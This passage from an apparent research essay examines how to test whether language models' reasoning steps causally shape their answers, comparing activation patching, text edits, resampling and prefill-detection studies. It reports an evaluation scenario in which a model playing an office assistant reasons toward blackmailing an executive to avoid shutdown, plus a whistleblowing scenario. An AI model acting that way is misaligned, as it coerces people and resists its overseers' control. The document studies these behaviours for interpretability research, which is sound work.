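A simpler explanation for the variation with chain length may be that the experimenters also edited the last step of each chain, which already contains the answer. (They made 873 text edits, and leaving out the last steps would have allowed at most 750.) Changing "Step 2: Kuvo" to "Step 2: Mipo" tests little more than whether the model copies a name from one line to the next. Last steps make up half of the steps in a two-step chain and a sixth of those in a six-step chain. If they caused the entire gap, and did so equally at every length, a gap of 20.2 points at two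 steps would imply one of 6.7 at six, close to the reported 6.6.

Two figures aren't enough to establish this, but separate results for the last steps would be. If the pattern held, the two methods would give similar results for intermediate reasoning and differ mainly on copying. A control for the text edits would also help, such as writing "Tarn" in a remark about another chain, because the 88.2% has no baseline like the 11.3% for random patches.

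On present evidence, patching probably misses some real dependence, and in some of the successful text edits the model is probably just copying the edited name. Text edits don't give a strict upper bound on dependence, because in 14 cases only patching produced the target, and a text edit can also fail when the model corrects the false name.

### What two small models can support

Qwen3-1.7B reached the target after 54.8% of patches and 67.6% of text edits. The difference is 12.8 points, but the paper gives 9.9, perhaps because it compares only steps with both results. The rate for patching fell from 68.4% on two-step questions to 29.7% on six-step ones. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane interpret this to mean that the smaller model's steps become narration as questions get harder.

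It seems at least as likely that the smaller model failed to finish the altered chain. Its text-edit rate was only 9 to 19 points higher than its patching rate at every length, so the text-edit rate must have been below 50% at six steps. The model also produced only 120 usable runs from the 250 questions. If it often makes mistakes on ordinary chains, it will often make them after an edit too. Giving it the altered facts as a new question would show how often it can reach the target.

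The two models were also compared on different questions, because each was tested only on those it had answered correctly. Pan and Pan found that this kind of selection raised scores on their arithmetic tasks. Here it probably favours the smaller model, because more than half of its questions were excluded and the remaining ones were presumably easier. The larger model's advantage may therefore be even greater than measured, but two models from one family are too few to establish a trend with size.

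The experiment shows that written steps can carry specific content into an answer, and that two reasonable tests of this can differ by about 11 points. It would be a mistake to subtract 11 points from text-edit scores on other tasks, because the models, the possible shortcuts and the number of copied answers will all differ.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues got a very different result with the same Qwen3-4B. They replaced the activations at its reasoning tokens with those from a run without reasoning, and measured the fall d in the log-probability of the answer. As a placebo, they patched the same number of random tokens outside the reasoning, which gave a fall c. Apart from a rule that sets very small effects to zero, their score for each layer is

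max(0, d − c) / (d + c).

If d is 0.6 and c is 0.2, the score is 0.5. If both are 0.6, the score is 0, even though patching the reasoning had a considerable effect. Qwen3-4B's average score was 0.0000 on 20 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that mostly need general knowledge. That is a small sample, and the results table gives identical figures for two other models, so it may contain a copying error. The contrast with the lookup task is still plausible, because a model may already know the answer to a general-knowledge question but has to look up who Zorp's friend is.

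## How far do unnatural edited inputs distort the test?

Placebo edits can show that a model reacts to changes that shouldn't matter. One likely reason is that the edited text is unfamiliar to the model. Changing the weight in P1 from 18 t to 24 t alters the answer the graph implies, but it also inserts into the reply a sentence that the model didn't write and might never have written. If the answer changes, either the new weight or the unfamiliar text could be the cause. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for the difference between edited text and the text a model normally reads or writes.

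Unnatural edits can make a score too high or too low. An odd sentence might cause the model to change an answer that didn't depend on the edited statement, which raises the score, or to disregard a statement it would otherwise have used, which lowers it.

At least four things can make an edited graph unfamiliar:

| Source | Example in the truck graph | Comparison that leaves the answer unchanged |
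|---|---|---|
| Missing material | P1 is gone, but C1 still cites it | Delete a premise of some conclusion that the answer doesn't use |
| Internal contradiction | P1 reads 24 t, but C1 still reads "under the limit" | Give two different widths for the river |
| Foreign style | P1 reads "Gross vehicle mass: 24,000 kg" among plain sentences | "Gross vehicle mass: 18,000 kg" |
| Broken format | A line break disappears, so that P1 and P2 run together | The same lost line break, with the weight still at 18 t |

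Careful editing can prevent the last two. Gaps and contradictions are harder to avoid because the change in meaning that the experimenter wants to test often creates them. If the question says that the truck weighs 18 t, no wording of P1 will make 24 t look natural. If the weight appears only in P1 and the experimenter chose it at random, 24 t is about as natural as 18 t, but then the model didn't write P1.

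### Deleting pixels and words

Researchers met this problem earlier when testing explanations of image classifiers. These explanations rank an image's pixels by their importance to the classification. A common test replaced the top-ranked pixels with an uninformative value and measured how far accuracy fell. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) object that the altered images come from a different distribution than the training images, so accuracy might fall even if the missing pixels were unimportant.

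They showed how large this effect can be by randomly replacing 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels evidently held most of the necessary information, and most of the original fall seems to have come from the images' unfamiliar look.

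Hooker and colleagues' remedy, "remove and retrain", deletes the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images and trains a new model from scratch. Its main weakness is that it tests a different model. They acknowledge this, but reason that if the new model also does badly, the missing pixels were probably informative to the old one. If the new model does well, the result is harder to interpret, because the new model may have found the same information in other pixels.

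This weakness is severe for reasoning graphs. If no training example gives the truck's weight in P1, the new model will learn to take it from the question, and its success would not show whether the original model used P1. Retraining a large language model this way would also take too much compute, since the image study needed 540 altered datasets and five training runs on each.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give a different account of the problem with unfamiliar inputs. They argue that for a single trained model, replacing some words clearly causes the change in the prediction. But people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its training data, and on an input unlike anything in that data, the prediction partly reflects accidents such as the random starting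 values of the model's weights. In their example, a classifier learns to rate single words as positive or negative, and the test replaces each word with a blank marker. The classifier never saw the marker in training, so its rating of the marker is largely arbitrary, yet every importance score uses that rating as its baseline.

On this view, if the model answers "cannot tell" because C1 cites a missing P1, the edit caused the answer but may reveal little about how the model uses a complete graph. The argument is probably weaker for a large language model than for a small classifier, because the language model was trained on plenty of incomplete and contradictory text, though such text is probably rare in its own reasoning.

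Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing random words, treating a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign of more familiar input. The best methods hid the words from the model's attention or replaced them with a blank marker. Averaging over plausible words suggested by a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though that text should look the most natural. But a fluent replacement can change the correct answer, for example by turning "the truck weighs __ t" into "the truck weighs 30 t". Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of familiarity when the replacement can change the meaning.

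Their remedy is to add copies of the training examples with most of the words removed, so that the model learns to handle such inputs. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised accuracy on altered inputs by up to 22.9 points. It also changed the importance scores considerably. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, hiding the words that a random search picked out as important lowered an ordinary model's confidence in its answer by 55.8 points, compared with 31.6 points for the specially trained model.

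The advantage over retraining after each removal is that developers can deploy this one model and test its individual predictions. Training this way doesn't help someone who wants to understand an existing model. The added copies also keep the original labels, which probably explains part of the smaller fall in confidence. In the truck example, such training would reward the model for answering "may cross" with the weight hidden, which would teach it to guess. The preference training by Somov and colleagues avoided this by rewarding the answer that the edited structure implies, but it also produced a model different from the original.

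### Removing links a few at a time

A graph neural network takes a graph as its input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as links, and predicts a property of it. An explanation picks out a part S of the graph G that supposedly determines the prediction. Two fidelity scores test the explanation:

Fid₊ = average of P(y | G) − P(y | G without S)

Fid₋ = average of P(y | G) − P(y | S alone),

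where y is the correct label. A good explanation has a high Fid₊ and a low Fid₋. These scores are close relatives of the deletion and sufficiency tests for statements.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, show why both can fail. In one dataset of molecules that may cause mutations, the explanation is only two bonds, and a network trained on whole molecules was not trained on two bonds in isolation. According to *GInX-Eval* (2023), the risk is even larger for graphs than for other inputs because graphs are discrete. A link is either present or absent, whereas a pixel can fade gradually.

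Zheng and colleagues therefore make smaller edits. For Fid₊, they remove each link in S with a probability of 10% and average over many samples. For Fid₋, they remove each link outside S with the same probability. They tested the scores on explanations they had damaged by known amounts. Fid₊ should fall as the damage grows, so its rank correlation with damage should be −1. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, the original Fid₊ had correlations ranging from −1.00 to 1.00. The new version had correlations of −0.99 or −1.00 in seven combinations, but 1.00 in the eighth, where the most damaged explanations scored highest.

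This remedy uses the original network, but it would handle redundancy poorly. If the truck graph has two independent sources for the weight and each has a 10% chance of removal, both disappear in only 1% of samples. Both versions of the score also ignore an explanation's size, so an explanation that names the entire graph scores perfectly. According to Zheng and colleagues, *GInX-Eval* instead fine-tunes the network after each removal, which again changes the model. Plain deletion is still in use, for example in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026).

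### Renaming terms in logic puzzles

An edit stands out less in a text that already consists of invented words. Nakamura (2026), in *Interventional Grounding Audits*, uses 50 such puzzles from ProntoQA, a collection of synthetic deduction problems. A simplified puzzle might read:

- Rex is a bunpus.
- Every bunpus is a belnus.
- Every belnus is a belvus.

GPT-4o writes "Rex is a belnus" as its first step and "Rex is a belvus" as its second. The real puzzles need three to five steps and come with proofs that show which premises each step requires.

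To test the premise "every bunpus is a belnus", Nakamura replaces "belnus" with a new word, "zqbelnus", and has GPT-4o solve the altered puzzle from the start. A consistent substitution replaces the word in every premise, so the chain still holds and the first step should become "Rex is a zqbelnus". A local substitution replaces it only in the premise being tested, so the third premise no longer connects to the second and "Rex is a belvus" no longer follows. As a placebo edit, Nakamura rewords premises, for example from "All X are Y" to "Every X is a Y". A program puts each conclusion in a standard form, and a step counts as dependent on a premise if the substitution changes its conclusion but the rewording doesn't.

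The table compares the dependencies each method finds with those in the proofs. Precision is the share of found dependencies that are in the proof, and recall is the share of the proof's dependencies that the method finds.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency (no edits) | 0.226 | 0.715 | 0.343 |
| String comparison | 0.801 | 0.774 | 0.787 |
| Consistent substitution | 0.794 | 0.820 | 0.806 |
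| Both substitutions, with a filter | 0.756 | 0.895 | 0.819 |

The filter removes cases in which a local substitution changed a step only because it had already changed the step before.

Consistent substitution scored much higher than self-consistency (0.806 against 0.343), but self-consistency is a weak baseline. It counts every premise as necessary if the model repeats the same steps over several runs. A simple string comparison scored 0.787, within the 95% confidence interval for consistent substitution (0.760 to 0.852). With Claude Sonnet 4.5 the two were practically equal, at 0.874 and 0.872. The rewording control also made almost no difference, because the standard forms had already removed most differences in wording. Of the 39 false alarms with GPT-4o, 36 came from random variation between runs, which the single rewording run evidently didn't detect.

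The local substitutions show the confound directly, because breaking the chain of reasoning changed the form of the output as well as its content. Nakamura's program could interpret 95.3% of the original outputs, 92.9% after consistent substitutions and 90.3% after rewordings, but only 69.2% after local substitutions.

### Why two-thirds of the puzzles looked wrong

Nakamura also reports that in 33 of the 50 puzzles (66%), the model's answer was correct but at least one step didn't respond to a premise it needed. Nakamura calls this "right answer, wrong reasoning". In all 33 puzzles, that premise was the one that introduces the individual, such as "Rex is a bunpus".

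This happens because the test can't detect that a step depends on its premises when a consistent substitution leaves the conclusion unchanged. The substitution turns the first two premises into "Rex is a zqbunpus" and "every zqbunpus is a belnus". It still follows that Rex is a belnus, so even a model that reasons perfectly should keep the step the same. This is like doubling both the truck's weight and the bridge's limit, then concluding that the weight doesn't matter because the truck is still under the limit.

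Judging by the scores, the test found all 150 dependencies where the replaced word appears in the conclusion and missed all 33 others it could score. We can therefore learn almost nothing about GPT-4o's reasoning from the 66%, which mainly reflects how many puzzles had a step of this second kind that the program could read and match to the proof. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote more uniformly, the figure was 49 out of 50. Nakamura documents the blind spot and notes that local substitution can detect some of these dependencies, but the label "wrong reasoning" is still misleading.

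An earlier version of the paper gave the figure as 28%, but the editing and scoring programs both had faults. The editing program sometimes stacked substitutions, so one premise could contain "zqzqzqfumpus" and another "zqfumpus", which broke a chain that should have stayed intact. The scoring program matched the model's steps to the proof by number, so if a model began by restating a premise, its later steps could be compared with the wrong parts of the proof. Nakamura corrected both faults and collected new outputs, and the figure rose to 66%. The original 28% included two puzzles that the blind spot didn't explain, while the corrected figure included none.

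The faulty edits had also created an apparent model behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 had often objected that the chain was broken instead of completing it, which the earlier version described as "meta-reasoning". When the edits were coherent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the renamed chain. The older model was no longer available, so the comparison is imperfect. Faulty edits are still a convincing explanation for the objections, because the chains really had been broken.

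This experiment edits the puzzle, not the model's statements, and reruns the model. All the reasoning after the edit is the model's own, which avoids much of the distribution shift. But the result shows only that the steps respond to the puzzle. GPT-4o could still pass by deriving every conclusion directly from the premises, without using its earlier steps.

### Letting the model write the replacement

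Resampling makes natural edits to the model's own text. The experimenter keeps the reasoning up to a chosen sentence, has the model write that sentence and everything after it many times, and sorts the results by the content of the new sentence. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if not.

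They compared off-policy and on-policy sentences in a scenario where a model plays an office assistant. The assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. They took reasoning that had led to blackmail and inserted sentences that might prevent it, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were written by hand, came from another model, or came from the same model in a different context. The on-policy sentences were generated by the model itself at that point and selected for similar meaning.

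The off-policy sentences mostly had effects near zero. The resampled ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Unfamiliar edits therefore understated the reasoning's influence here, whereas in the image study they exaggerated the pixels' importance.

The immediate effects differed less than this suggests. In the text next to the insertion, the model ignored 24.5% of handwritten sentences and 11.4% of resampled ones, but it changed its plan about equally often (64.7% and 67.4%). In a similar whistleblowing scenario, the gap was larger, with the model changing its plan after 78.5% of handwritten sentences and 87.4% of resampled ones.

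Familiarity may not be the only reason for the larger effects. A resampled expression of doubt can include a specific reason that fits the situation, while a handwritten one may be more general. Macar and colleagues matched the sentences by approximate meaning, so they could still differ in this way. Comparing a resampled sentence with a close paraphrase in a foreign style would better isolate the effect of familiarity.

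Resampling also exposes a problem with deletion, which is that a model may write the missing content again. If the experimenter deletes P1 but the question gives the truck's weight, the model may well write "since the truck weighs 18 t" a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore count how many times they have to resample before the content stays away, and call this number its resilience. They then measure the effect of a sentence S using only runs in which its content never returns:

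importance of S = KL(answers in runs without the content of S ‖ answers in runs with S).

The model's statements about its own survival disappeared after about one to four rounds and had almost no effect on blackmail, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. All types of sentence had looked about equally important before Macar and colleagues excluded runs where the content returned.

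This exclusion can introduce its own bias, because it selects runs by what the model writes after the edit. Suppose that in some runs the model concludes early that the bridge is closed, so it leaves out the truck's weight and answers "may not cross". Keeping only the runs that don't mention the weight would make the weight look important, even though the closure determined the answer.

Macar and colleagues consider the amount of computation the main limitation of resampling, since they generate 100 continuations for each sentence. For reasoning graphs, the lack of control over what the model writes is at least as serious. A model that has just read that the truck weighs 18 t might write "24 t" once in thousands of attempts, or never. So resampling can show what happens when the model phrases or orders its reasoning differently, but it can't supply the specific false premise whose consequences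 the experimenter wants to trace.

### Do models notice altered text in their own replies?

An edit might also affect a model because it recognises the edit as someone else's work. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this with four open-weight reasoning models. They altered half of the reasoning traces, warned the models that a trace might have been changed and asked whether it had. Accuracy was generally only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, and the difference was often not significant, even when the second half of a trace was missing. Without the warning, the models did no better than chance. They were also no better at detecting changes to their own traces than to those of other models.

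When the models were told that one step had changed and asked to find it, they found only a few percent of deleted or paraphrased steps on a set of exam questions, but between 42.5% and 89.5% of irrelevant inserted steps. In a separate test, detection fell well below chance when the inserted step was relevant but didn't follow from the rest. A change from 18 t to 24 t might therefore escape notice too, but Napa and colleagues didn't test changed values.

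Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found more awareness in some closed models. They asked models about harmless preferences, such as independent or blockbuster games, and kept only the questions that a model answered consistently. They then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's reply. When asked afterwards whether any of the text had been inserted, Claude Opus 4.5 reported the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on its type, and never reported one when the text was its own. With the most helpful instructions, it detected 95% of changes to its reasoning. So a model may be able to recognise far more edits than it reports when asked a simple question.

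Claude Opus 4.5 also returned to its original preference after 48.6% of the changes to its reasoning. In about half of those cases, it didn't identify the text as foreign. Those cases look the same as edits that had no effect, although a model may also return to a stable preference without noticing the edit. Wang and colleagues found that an edit's style mainly affected whether models identified it, while the preference it expressed mainly affected whether they followed it. Matching the style of P1 to the rest of the graph may therefore stop a model from flagging the edit without making it accept the new weight.

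Formatting can also reveal an edit. In one test, the evaluation software added hidden tags to some messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it hadn't written those messages, and its judgements changed considerably once the tags were gone.

Models seldom mention an edit unprompted. When asked only to continue a conversation containing a replaced reply, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever commented on the replacement. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) favours measuring these unprompted reactions because models tend to say yes when asked whether they noticed a change. This bias can't explain the results above, since Napa and colleagues left half of the traces unaltered and Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms about its preferences. It could matter in another test by Wang and colleagues, which had no genuine conversations for comparison. In that test, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned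 88% of inserted conversations that showed harmful behaviour.

### Natural edits and precise ones

A handwritten change to 24 t gives an exact target answer but may look out of place. A resampled sentence fits its context but is limited to what the model is likely to write. Another experiment in *Thought Branches* suggests a compromise. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They then moved the first part of its reasoning to a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the transplanted part got longer, and the increase was usually gradual.

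An experimenter could do the same with the truck graph by asking the model about a 24 t truck and placing the resulting graph after the question about the 18 t truck. The graph would keep the model's own style and format, and the target would clearly be "may not cross". It would still contradict the question unless the question left out the weight. Swapping the whole graph would also test it only as a whole. Transplanting only P1 would test that statement specifically, but P1 would then conflict with C1.

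Since each method has a different flaw, a result is more convincing if several methods agree. A sound study would also report:

- **A random sample of the edited texts.** Readers could then spot errors like the stacked prefixes.
- **Whether each type of edit can change the conclusion at all.** Working this out first would have shown that Nakamura's consistent substitutions couldn't test the premise about Rex.
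- **How probable the edited text is.** Where the model's token probabilities are available, an experimenter can compare the relevant edit with the original text and the placebo. The best placebo is about as improbable as the relevant edit.
- **Unreadable outputs for each type of edit.** A large difference, like the one between local and consistent substitutions, means that the edits affected more than the conclusion.
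- **How often the model objects to the text or returns to its old answer.** The same count for unedited text shows how often this happens anyway.
- **A comparison with resampled or transplanted text.** If doing this for every item is too expensive, a random subset would show whether the handwritten edits over- or understate the effect.
- **Results before and after any training.** An experimenter who trains a model on edited graphs to make them familiar has two models to describe, and only the first can show how the original model used its graph.
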